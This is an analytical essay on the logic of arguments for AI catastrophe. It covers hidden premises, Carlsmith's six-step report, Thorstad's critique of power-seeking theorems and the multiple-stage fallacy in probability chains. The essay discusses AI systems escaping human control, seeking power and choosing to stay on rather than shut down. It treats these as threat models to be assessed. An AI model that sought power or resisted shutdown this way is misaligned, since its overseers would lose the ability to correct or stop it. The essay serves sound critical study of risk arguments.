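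Readers made a similar point when Cannon posted a summary for discussion, titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One wrote that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another objected that premise 1 is too strong, since most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control. The authors replied that they had meant AI definitely would escape, but that perhaps the argument didn't require this.

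Häggström's defence also has a hidden premise, which he acknowledges. The defence would mostly fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out, and he thinks this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe without bringing it close to zero. He also admits that part of his reasoning is circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Even a perfectly moral AI might not be safe for people. If morality requires maximising pleasure, for example, the AI might replace humans with something that feels more of it.

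The charge of equivocation is weaker against Linch's version than against the two-premise one, because he describes AI that is better than people at economic and military tasks, and an AI could excel at those without caring about ethics. But he still needs to assume that a mind capable of taking over the world wouldn't first correct its own goals. This disputed assumption belongs between his third and fourth steps. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because, in living things, intelligence evolved to serve values and can't be separated from them. Even if this is also true of machines, the values a machine's intelligence serves needn't be friendly to people.

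Another post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects to a different inference in the argument. Bostrom's thesis is that an intelligent AI could in principle have almost any goal. That is a reason not to assume that such an AI will be good, but it doesn't show that a bad one is likely. The post argues that people who move from "possible" to "likely" will overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

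### When a theorem supports a different premise

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems seeking power, and one common reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*. In Bostrom's version, some things, such as survival and resources, would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that this treats several different claims as one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, showing that power would be useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would pursue it. The argument requires a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many AI systems would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

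Some researchers have tried to support mathematically the claim that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which models an agent moving between states with different rewards. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, or it can stay on and then choose between two rooms. The three outcomes carry rewards of 3, 1 and 0, which can be arranged in six ways. Shutting down is best only in the two arrangements where it carries the 3, so staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, a choice that leaves at least as many options open as another is the better choice in at least as many arrangements of the rewards.

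Thorstad first objects that this supports the wrong premise. The theorem would help to explain why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to do so. "Power" in the model means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an AI that wanted only to save the whales would be better placed if it stayed on.

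He also thinks the counting proves too little. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with ten harmless ones, in which the AI does something like counting sheep. With twelve outcomes now possible, the best reward falls on a harmless one in ten arrangements out of twelve. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, most AI systems would choose a harmless state, and the danger would be easy to remove. If a sophisticated AI would see the ten states as more or less the same, then counting states isn't a good guide to what it would do.

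Dung had already answered a related worry by arguing that people who hold back from seizing power often do so because they care about others, and that an AI whose goals leave out human welfare would have no such reason. His argument assumes that the AI single-mindedly optimises for its goals. Dung thinks current training methods give some reason to expect such an AI, but grants that an AI with messier motives might hold back.

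Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. He told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but not that a more capable AI would act on such knowledge. Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström about whether it would. Thorstad's case is strongest as a criticism of the existing arguments, which may fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit even if it is true.

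### A book title with one premise

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compressed the case into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligent AI. The title is a conditional, so its truth doesn't depend on whether such AI is possible or whether anyone will build it. A reader who wants the probability that everyone dies has to add claims about both.

The title is otherwise harder to defend than Linch's argument. "Anyone" implies that the builder's skill and caution make no difference. "Everyone dies" is also a stronger claim than loss of control, since an AI in charge might ignore people or keep them alive. Linch and Dung both try to justify the step from loss of control to extinction. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment because the AI could use the resources that people live on, and because killing people would prevent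 them from interfering.

The title also has no "can" or "probably". Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the title is true, and that everyone dies only if six further claims all hold, from faulty goals to failed correction. By the chain rule, those six claims must then have an average conditional probability of more than 98%. Few people who agree with the title will have considered whether they are that sure of each claim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their conclusion in the book itself, which may include steps that the title omits.

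### Hedges disappear too

Shortening an argument also tends to remove its expressions of doubt. Linch told readers he had deliberately dropped many of his usual signs of uncertainty because he thought the essay would be more pleasant to read without them.

The four steps leave out some of the essay's qualifications, so a reader who sees only the steps gets a more confident argument than the one Linch makes. In step 1, he writes that AI "will become" better than people, but the text below it includes "probably". In step 3, he writes that "we cannot specify" what AI systems will want, but the essay concludes that "we can't fully specify" it, and he writes that shaping an AI's behaviour probably works up to a point. He adds in a footnote that the right attitude to the exact timing is to be highly confused.

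The essay still ran to about 2,500 words, not counting footnotes and captions, although Linch had aimed for 1,000 to 1,200. In the post introducing it, Linch (2026) admitted that he had included extraneous details because he couldn't make the piece interesting without them. He had also meant to address objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice, but he managed this for only a few.

Linch did leave some things out to save space. One reader suggested mentioning that a few people in control of obedient superhuman AI might also be bad for everyone else. He declined, partly because it would lengthen the essay and partly because the idea of a power-hungry chief executive might distract from his main point. His argument doesn't need that claim, since it describes a separate route to a bad outcome. He did answer objections that would defeat his argument if they were right, including that AI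 will remain a chatbot and that developers can train bad behaviour away.

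## When is it fair to leave a premise unstated?

Most everyday arguments leave something out. A reference article from EBSCO, a research-database company, gives the example "Socrates is mortal because he is a human", which omits the premise that all humans are mortal. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. *Enthymemes* (2006), a conference paper on argumentation, quotes an encyclopedia that defines it as an argument that is invalid if taken literally but becomes valid once the reader supplies claims "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement".

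It is fair to leave "humans are mortal" out of the Socrates example because nobody doubts it. Linch's four steps also rely on unstated premises, but many people doubt several of those premises.

### Filling the gap

Before judging a missing premise, a reader has to decide what it is, and there is usually more than one candidate. Take Anna's short version, "my meeting ends at five, so I'll be home for dinner". Any of these would complete it:

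- If my meeting ends at five, I'll be home for dinner.
- If my meeting ends at five, I'll catch the 5:30 train, and it will get me home for dinner.
- Whenever my meetings end at five, I'm home for dinner.

The first claim is the weakest one that makes the argument valid. Any other claim that makes it valid must imply the first, so none can be more probable. The first is also the safest to attribute to Anna, since she can't deny it without giving up her argument.

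*Enthymemes* points out that a reader can make any argument valid by adding a suitable premise. "The moon is full, so Anna will be home for dinner" becomes valid with the premise "if the moon is full, Anna will be home for dinner", but adding that premise gives her family no reason to expect her.

Adding the premise "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion" makes an argument valid, but it only moves the doubt from the inference into a premise. Logicians count an "if … then" claim as false only when the first part is true and the second is false, so the chance that the added premise is false equals the inferential gap. In Anna's case, the meeting has a 90% chance of ending at five, and if it does, she has an 80% chance of catching the train. Assume that she is home for dinner only if she catches it. The gap is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, so the added premise has a probability of 82%. The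 premises of the new argument have a joint probability of 72%, which was already the chance that the meeting ends at five and Anna gets home for dinner. The family still doesn't know that her getting home depends on a train.

The second candidate is what Anna would probably say if someone asked her how she knew. The Dutch argumentation scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst distinguished the *logical minimum*, the bare "if … then" claim, from the *pragmatic optimum*, the most informative claim that the context allows a listener to attribute to the speaker. The informative claim can't be more probable than the bare one, but people can check it against a timetable.

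The third candidate is a general rule. CNRS's *Enthymeme*, a dictionary entry from the French national research organisation, describes the enthymeme in rhetoric as an instance of a general argument scheme. People can test a rule on other cases, such as last week's meetings, but it claims more than Anna needs, since she is only talking about tonight.

Rules of this kind usually have exceptions. Aristotle wrote of conclusions that come about "either universally or for the most part", and Rapp's (2022) *Supplement to Aristotle's Rhetoric* describes a reading on which the phrase applies to the premises rather than to the inference. On that reading, the premises are only usually true, and the conclusion follows from their usually being true. One such premise may be good enough for dinner plans, but several in a row can leave the conclusion less likely than not.

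A critic who supplies the missing premise in someone else's argument can make it too weak or too strong. If the premise says only that the conclusion is true if the stated premises are, it gives the critic nothing specific to examine. Refuting a premise stronger than the argument needs, on the other hand, doesn't refute the argument. Linch, for example, doesn't have to assume that every AI with unusual goals will try to kill people.

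### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

It might seem that a careful author should simply state everything. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed in 1895 that nobody can. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two discuss an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
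- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

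C is the same kind of premise as "if my meeting ends at five, I'll be home for dinner", and adding it fails to help for a similar reason. Anyone who accepts the step from A and B to Z doesn't need C, and anyone who rejects that step can also reject the step from A, B and C to Z. Philosophers usually conclude that a rule for drawing conclusions is different from a premise, so at some point people have to use the rule rather than write it down.

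No argument states all of its premises, so a fair argument can't be required to. *Enthymemes* similarly compares a stated argument to the visible top of an iceberg, which would make every argument an enthymeme.

This doesn't excuse every omission. The Tortoise grants all the facts and refuses only to use a rule of logic, whereas someone who doubts that an AI could overcome human resistance is doubting a claim about the world. An author can state that claim in a sentence, just as Anna can mention her train. Leaving it out is a fault only if the audience wouldn't grant it.

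### One argument, two readers

The same omission can therefore be fair to one reader and unfair to another. This came up in a forum discussion of Logan Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. Zoellner wanted an argument of a sentence or two, with each claim either self-evident or backed by evidence. He wanted it short because a longer argument has more details that must be true.

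One reader replied that the length of an argument depends largely on which premises the speaker and audience already share. Explaining a new argument about AI risk to a newcomer takes many more sentences than explaining it to someone who knows the field. Many of the extra sentences only clarify what the speaker means, so the argument doesn't fail if one of them is wrong.

Another reader answered that this is about communication, not truth. Both points are right. Shared premises can make a short argument a good way to talk to a particular person, but they don't make its conclusion more likely, as the example of Anna's unmentioned train shows.

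The first of these readers then offered a short argument that a superintelligent AI won't have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give an AI any particular set of values and most of the people building the most advanced systems don't see this as a real problem. He addressed it to people who already expect superintelligent AI within a few decades.

Suppose two people read the argument. Maya is 95% sure that superhuman AI is coming. Tom gives it a 30% chance, because he thinks AI will probably never be more than a useful chatbot. Both give a 50% chance that superhuman AI, if it comes, will have unfriendly values. This puts the chance of unfriendly superhuman AI at 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%, for Maya and 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, for Tom. If they consider only the stated part of the argument, both will say 50%, which is close to Maya's 48% but more than three times Tom's 15%.

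Even Maya may not grant everything the short argument assumes. The other reader in the discussion objected that it assumes AI systems will be agents driven by values, and that humans have a coherent set of values for them to differ from. He added that the public and political leaders don't share these assumptions. Someone can expect very capable AI without accepting either one. The argument's author had called it self-evidently true while admitting that Zoellner and many others disagreed, and a later commenter pointed out that a claim many people dispute can't be self-evident.

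### Should the case be put in premises at all?

Some people doubt that listing premises is a good way to present the case to any audience. When Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical version of the argument, Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of relevant considerations. *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, a forum post about the exchange, suggests the two partly talked past each other. Chalmers saw plenty of considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning".

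The post then attempts such a chain, using the term *utility function* for a measure of how good each outcome is by an agent's own standards. Its core, in paraphrase, is:

1. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
2. If so, an unreliable process for choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one.
3. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, is an unreliable process for this.
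4. So the AI that people train will most likely have a hostile utility function.

Step 2 is close to the bare "if … then" claim, because it connects step 1 to the conclusion without explaining why the connection holds. A more informative premise would be that an unreliable process chooses more or less at random from all the possibilities, but that is much easier to doubt. Most objects are undrinkable, but if Anna sends her forgetful brother out for milk, he is more likely to come home with the wrong milk than with a brick. The post supports step 3 by comparing gradient descent with natural selection, which gave people various substitutes for the goal of spreading their genes. This is some evidence that training misses its target, but it doesn't show that it misses at random.

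Bensinger published his answer to Chalmers on 7 May 2023. He offered his premises only as a way to organise discussion, so that people could say which ones they wanted to examine. The argument concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can, and in paraphrase it runs:

1. Without breakthroughs in alignment (getting AI to want what its developers intend), such an AI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
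2. Without such breakthroughs, it won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make it capable enough to understand its situation and to kill everyone.
4. If it's very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will come in time, then, given 1 to 3, it's very likely that early AI of this kind will kill everyone.
5. It's very likely that neither kind will come in time.

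Premise 4 is another premise of the form "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion". Bensinger calls it fairly obvious, but he also notes that it could fail, because each of the first three premises is only a "strong default" and three strong defaults might not together amount to "very likely". Suppose a reader gives 90% to each of the first three premises and to premise 5, each conditional on the earlier ones. The joint probability is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which few people would call very likely. To reach 90%, the four figures would have to average more than 97%.

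One of Bensinger's suggested replies is to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. That saves premise 4 but makes premises 1 to 3 harder to accept.

He also chose his premises to suit the audience. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which he had published a few weeks earlier, makes ten points, and in it he says the core concern fits into a tweet. It locates the danger in any plan powerful enough to achieve something very difficult, whatever kind of mind produced it. In the answer to Chalmers, he wrote more about AI systems having goals, mainly because he expected Chalmers's readers to be quite different from his own. He wrote about human survival because he thought a wide range of readers would see at once why it matters, although he cares more about whether anything of value exists afterwards.

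No version of the argument for AI catastrophe became standard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that they wanted to engage with critics of their AI company, Mechanize, but found "no standard argument to respond to". When authors adjust their premises to each audience, outsiders have trouble finding one version to criticise.

A similar dispute took place in 2021, when Carlsmith invited comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A critic named Ben worried that using six premises, each with a probability, would obscure the truth. He preferred Bostrom's method, which he described as taking a single simple argument and examining it from many angles until it either breaks or produces something surprising. He doubted that Bostrom had ever rested anything important on a six-step probabilistic argument. He also thought that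 Carlsmith, by making the argument probabilistic, had lost most of the tools Bostrom uses to catch mistakes.

Carlsmith replied that he had the humbler aim of assessing an argument that people already took seriously, in a form that let them disagree with particular parts of it. He added that Bostrom's own book *Superintelligence* is easy to read as an argument with many steps: superintelligence will arrive eventually; it might arrive fast; if it does, one system will probably gain a decisive advantage; alignment will be hard; misaligned systems will seek power; so catastrophe is plausible. He wrote that people use arguments like this all the time, though they sometimes leave the premises unstated. Because Bostrom gave no probabilities, readers can't tell how likely he thought the catastrophe was.

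Ben had a point about catching mistakes. One counterexample refutes a step that is supposed to hold without exception, whereas an author who gave the step a probability of 80% can lower it to 75% and keep the rest of the argument. But some of the arguments he admired also have conclusions that are easier to establish. Bostrom's simulation argument concludes only that at least one of three claims is true. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by a given date requires many particular things to happen, and studying one simple argument closely doesn't remove any of those requirements.

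### Would the reader grant it if asked?

It is fair to leave a premise unstated when the intended readers would accept it if asked. The question has to be specific enough to show them what the premise assumes. Readers could easily agree that "if all this is true, it could end badly" without considering whether someone would fix the problem first. Asking whether they agree that "nobody will notice and correct the problem in time" makes them think about recalls, regulators and off switches.

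Linch wrote for newcomers, most of whom would probably grant that companies have strong reasons to build very capable AI, so he could safely have left that out. But many would hesitate to grant that people would fail to correct the AI in time, so omitting this step would mislead them, even if it is true. The test is about whether the author has been open with the audience. A fair argument can still be wrong, because readers who share a false belief will also grant it when asked.

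The reader also has to accept all the missing steps together. Someone who is 95% sure of each of seven unstated claims, given the ones before it, would readily accept any one of them, but should be only about 70% sure that all seven are true.

An author writing for the public can't ask every reader whether they accept a premise, and readers will differ as much as Maya and Tom. Often the easiest solution is to mention the doubtful step briefly, as Linch does with "Without anybody to stop them, probably."

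## Does splitting a case into many steps make it look too improbable?

Someone who follows Carlsmith and spells out every doubtful step ends up multiplying a long list of probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks this tends to give answers that are far too low. He named the error the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, and his main example was a forecast about American politics.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, when Donald Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver argued that Trump still had six stages to survive. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame, when party leaders might try to stop him at the convention.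 Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%.

Trump won the nomination, but this proves little, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky tested Silver's estimate by looking at the last two stages once Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied that Trump would then have a 25% chance of the nomination (0.5 × 0.5). In late March 2016, betting markets put his chance at about 75%. Silver may still have been right in August to think the nomination unlikely. His alleged mistake was to think that Trump, after passing four stages, would have only an even chance at each of the other two.

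The test is a good one, but it shows less than it seems to, partly because the market price moved. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver as saying that the betting exchange Betfair had Trump at 56% on 1 April, down from about 70% the week before. Silver also doubted that the prices made sense, because bettors saw a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. If so, Trump could win on the first ballot at most 37% of the time, and the other 19 percentage points of his 56% had to come from contested conventions. Even with these doubts, the 56% price was more than twice 25%.

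The bettors also knew how comfortably Trump had passed the four stages and how he stood in the latest polls. Silver's 50% had to cover every way Trump might get that far, including narrowly. Some of the gap between 25% and 75% therefore comes from news that arrived after August rather than from a mistake Silver made then.

Correcting the last two stages still leaves the forecast at only about 5%, because four stages at 50% each and a combined 75% for the last two give 0.0625 × 0.75. Anyone who thinks Trump's chances in August were much better than that has to find fault with the first four stages, which the test doesn't cover.

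### Failing to update on earlier steps

Yudkowsky alleges three faults in forecasts of this kind. The first is that people don't revise their view of the later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones. Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky guesses that Silver still pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, rather than a Trump who had already surprised everyone four times. People learn much more from watching an unlikely thing happen than from being asked to suppose that it has.

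The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two outlooks on a six-step argument for catastrophe. On the first, companies are reckless and alignment is hard, and each step has a probability of 0.95. On the second, people generally fix dangerous technology in time, and each step has a probability of 0.3. Within each outlook, the steps are independent.

The reader thinks there is a 50% chance that every step has a probability of 0.95 and a 50% chance that every step has a probability of 0.3. The probability that all six steps happen is 0.95⁶, or 74%, in the first case and 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%, in the second. The average of the two is 37%. Averaging the step probabilities first gives (0.95 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.625, and multiplying six of these gives 6%, about a sixth of that. This is too low because the steps don't have a probability of 0.625 in either case.

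The chain rule also gives 37% if the reader updates properly. Each step that happens is evidence for the first outlook, so it raises the probability of the next one.

| Step | Weight on the first outlook, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 6 | Over 99% | 0.95 |

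A reader who updates only after the first step, leaving steps 2 to 6 at 0.79 each, gets about 20%, which is closer to the right answer than 6% but still only about half of it.

The size of the error depends on how far apart the outlooks are. If each step has a probability of 0.7 on one outlook and 0.55 on the other, the average for a single step is still 0.625, but the correct answer is only 7%, against 6% from multiplying the averages. So the first fault matters a great deal for someone who can't decide between two very different outlooks, and hardly at all for someone who is moderately unsure about each step for separate reasons.

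Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps can also make a case look too probable. Suppose cheap AI would make it more likely that someone deploys a dangerous system, but less likely that defenses fail, because people would have more AI systems to defend themselves with. If an outlook with cheap AI puts these two steps at 0.9 and 0.3, and an equally likely outlook with expensive AI puts them at 0.3 and 0.9, each step averages 0.6 and the averages multiply to 36%. The correct answer is 27%, because each outlook gives 27% when its own two numbers are multiplied. Peter Bruce, a statistics teacher, makes the same point about elections in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*: success at one stage can improve or diminish the odds at the next.

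The dependence between stages in Silver's forecast was probably positive. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) compares his method to calculating the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row. In a real campaign, the qualities that help a candidate through one stage also help with the others, and winning brings momentum.

A formula from Laplace shows how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how resilient Trump is, and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *n* successes in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The chances of passing the six stages in turn are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, which multiply to 1/7, or 14%. This forecaster agrees with Silver that each stage, taken alone, has a 50% chance, but gets a final probability nine times as high as his. Once Trump has passed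 four stages, the forecaster gives him a 71% chance of passing the other two, close to the market odds.

But that isn't what Silver should have said. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that all 17 original candidates faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be only 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. At 14% each, the total would be well over 200%. A forecaster has to check that the candidates' probabilities add up to about 100%, which is easy to forget when studying only one candidate.

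### Avoiding probabilities near 1

Yudkowsky also complains that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. In late March, the market's 75% chance that Trump would win the nomination required roughly an 80% chance that he would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then survive the convention. Without the market, according to Arbital's entry, these numbers would have sounded overconfident. The people most likely to avoid such figures may be those who have read that claims made with 90% confidence usually come true less than 90% of the time.

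For six steps to give a total of 75%, their probabilities must average about 95%. A total of 10% requires an average of only 68%, and Carlsmith's original 5% required 61%. Reluctance to go above 90% on any step would therefore make it much harder for Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, to reach his estimate, but it can't be the main reason Carlsmith got 5%.

A general tendency to avoid extreme probabilities might still have lowered his answer. Someone who believes 0.8 at each of six steps, but writes 0.7 to sound modest, turns 26% into 12%. However, the same tendency raises very low probabilities, so a person who thinks one step will almost certainly fail will overstate the total risk. For example, someone who believes 0.9 at five steps and 0.05 at the sixth, but writes 0.8 and 0.2, turns 3% into 7%.

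Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and Bruce calls Silver's choice of six stages purely arbitrary. But splitting a stage, like merging premises, doesn't change the overall probability if the individual probabilities change to match. For example, if a 50% stage is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 71%, because 71% of 71% is about 50%.

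### Routes that skip a step

The third alleged fault is treating a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Arbital's example is that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Before the nomination, Yudkowsky had written that this fault didn't seem to play a critical role in Silver's forecast.

Whether Trump skipped the sixth stage depends on how the stage is worded. He skipped it if it is "wins a fight at the convention", but passed it if it is "isn't stopped at the convention". On the second wording, the mistake was to give the stage 50% when a candidate with a majority of delegates would almost certainly pass. That is an example of the first fault, so a critic who counted both faults would count the same mistake twice.

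If half of the risk from AI lies outside the listed steps, the true figure is twice the product of their probabilities, and if nine-tenths does, it is ten times the product. Carlsmith argued in the 2021 discussion of his draft that premises 4 to 6 are true in practically any catastrophe of the kind he meant, so the catastrophes his steps leave out are most likely ones where premise 2 (incentives) or premise 3 (difficulty) is false. He didn't think these made up more than about half of the risk, so including them would at most roughly double his 5%.

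Others have disagreed about the incentives premise. A critic complained that Carlsmith had allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A defender replied that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower claim, since some other kind of AI might be more competitive. The defender still thought that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, because an AI takeover could easily happen without those incentives. A narrow definition justifies a lower probability for the step, but it also leaves out more routes to catastrophe, so the total estimate will be too low unless their probability is added.

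### Is the method wrong, or only its misuse?

Yudkowsky advised giving up the method altogether. He wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning, and he called it "a doomed methodology".

Besides Silver's forecast, he cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Kaufman replied on 17 March 2016 in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He agrees that people can mislead themselves with long lists of steps, but denies that he did, and defends the method in general.

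On the first fault, he had said in a footnote that each probability was conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. For example, he thought a simulation of his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He conceded that earlier successes are hard to imagine vividly enough, and called this a real reason to take such predictions less seriously.

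Kaufman admitted that his first version had gone wrong on probabilities near the middle, because its many categories of "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a second version, though Yudkowsky still considered it a trick. Kaufman added that he wasn't a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability he would need to sign up.

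He thought no other route was worth counting. Future doctors might revive the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain, but he gave that a chance of less than 0.1%. This is the right kind of answer to the third fault. A critic has to show that another route is fairly probable, because an improbable one barely changes the total.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, by estimating the share of people who complete each step and multiplying. He said this does much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no figures. The comparison makes forecasts about AI look better supported than they are, because a business can observe thousands of visitors at every step, while nobody has observed even one civilisation go through the steps described in Carlsmith's six premises.

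A later forum commenter gave the most concise defence, jokingly describing a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. The rule is true, so a wrong answer must come from the inputs, either because people treated an optional stage as required or because they didn't update on the earlier stages. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because a valid formula will still produce bad forecasts if nearly everyone puts in numbers that are too low.

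### Saying "given" and meaning it

A more recent exchange shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has updated enough. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He used five stages:

| What has to happen | Probability, given the earlier stages |
| --- | --- |
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
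| Ordinary training doesn't align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods don't work either | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had happened. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI doesn't guarantee that everyone dies.

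Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that a forecaster can claim to have assumed the earlier stages but do it badly. He objected in particular to the blogger's remark that someone who takes "the outside view on each step" will find a lot of uncertainty. The outside view means judging a case by what usually happens in similar ones. Harms thinks it is no use deep inside a chain of assumptions, where the forecaster is supposed to be imagining one specific world. He gives an example in which the same error leads to pessimism. Someone who vaguely gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year would conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out within a century.

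If ordinary training fails, that suggests alignment is harder than people hoped, so better methods should look less promising than before. The blogger gives both alignment stages the same 30% chance of failure. He may not have updated the second figure to reflect the first failure, or he may have started well below 30% for the better methods and raised it. If the second figure should be 60%, his total doubles to about 5%.

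Harms also listed missing routes, including people deliberately misusing AI and a gradual loss of human control. But the blogger's 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and he had estimated misuse separately at about 8%. Misuse is a missing route only if the conclusion is meant to cover every kind of AI catastrophe.

### What correlated answers show

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum post, looks for the first fault in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to each of his six premises. Its author, who was about 75% confident in the post's claims, thinks critics give too much weight to alternative routes and too little to dependence between the steps.

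Six premises form 15 pairs. For each pair, the author calculated whether reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. The calculation used the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1. The correlation was positive in 13 of the 15 pairs. If each pair were a fair coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

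The author immediately warned readers to trust this almost not at all, for several reasons:

- The 15 correlations aren't independent, because they reuse the same six sets of answers. The coin-toss calculation therefore doesn't apply.
- The 0.4% is the chance of the data if there is no real pattern, which isn't the same as the chance that there is no real pattern given the data.
- The author left out one anonymous reviewer, and had to divide Soares's combined answers evenly among the separate premises.
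- The author wondered whether the statistic would have appeared in the post if it had pointed the other way.

Dividing Soares's answers evenly is more than a technicality, because it makes one reviewer's figures agree with each other by construction.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that any reviewer had failed to update. Suppose Maya gives 0.9 to each of the six steps and Tom gives 0.4, so that their answers are perfectly correlated across steps. Maya may have started at 0.7 for the last step and raised it to 0.9 after assuming the first five. Tom may be so sure of his outlook that assuming the earlier steps wouldn't change his mind about the later ones. The correlation measures how much reviewers disagree, while the first fault concerns how each reviewer handles their own uncertainty. A whole group could also ignore the earlier steps and show no correlation, if their answers differed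 only at random.

The correlation does matter to someone who can't decide whether to trust Maya or Tom. Maya's answers multiply to 53% and Tom's to 0.4%, so this person should average the two products to get 27%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying would give 0.65⁶, or 8%. This is the two-outlook example again, with a different person holding each outlook.

The post's better argument doesn't use the statistic. People usually estimate the risk from AI because somebody else thinks it is high. If the early steps happen, a sceptic has more reason to trust the people who predicted them, even if the sceptic still can't see why they were right. The post compares the sceptic to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days, and who should then hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on the fourth, even with entirely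 new reasons. How much a sceptic should hesitate depends on how risky the predictions were. Someone's correct prediction that companies would try to build powerful AI is little reason to trust their view on whether it would defeat humanity.

### Is there evidence of a general bias?

There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory on whether splitting a case into steps makes it look too improbable. Silver's forecast is a striking case, but critics picked it because it failed. If someone had written a six-stage forecast for each of the 17 candidates and given each a 2% chance, 16 of the forecasts would have looked fine, and nobody would have discussed them. Kaufman's cryonics estimate doesn't support either side, because no one knows yet whether cryonics will work.

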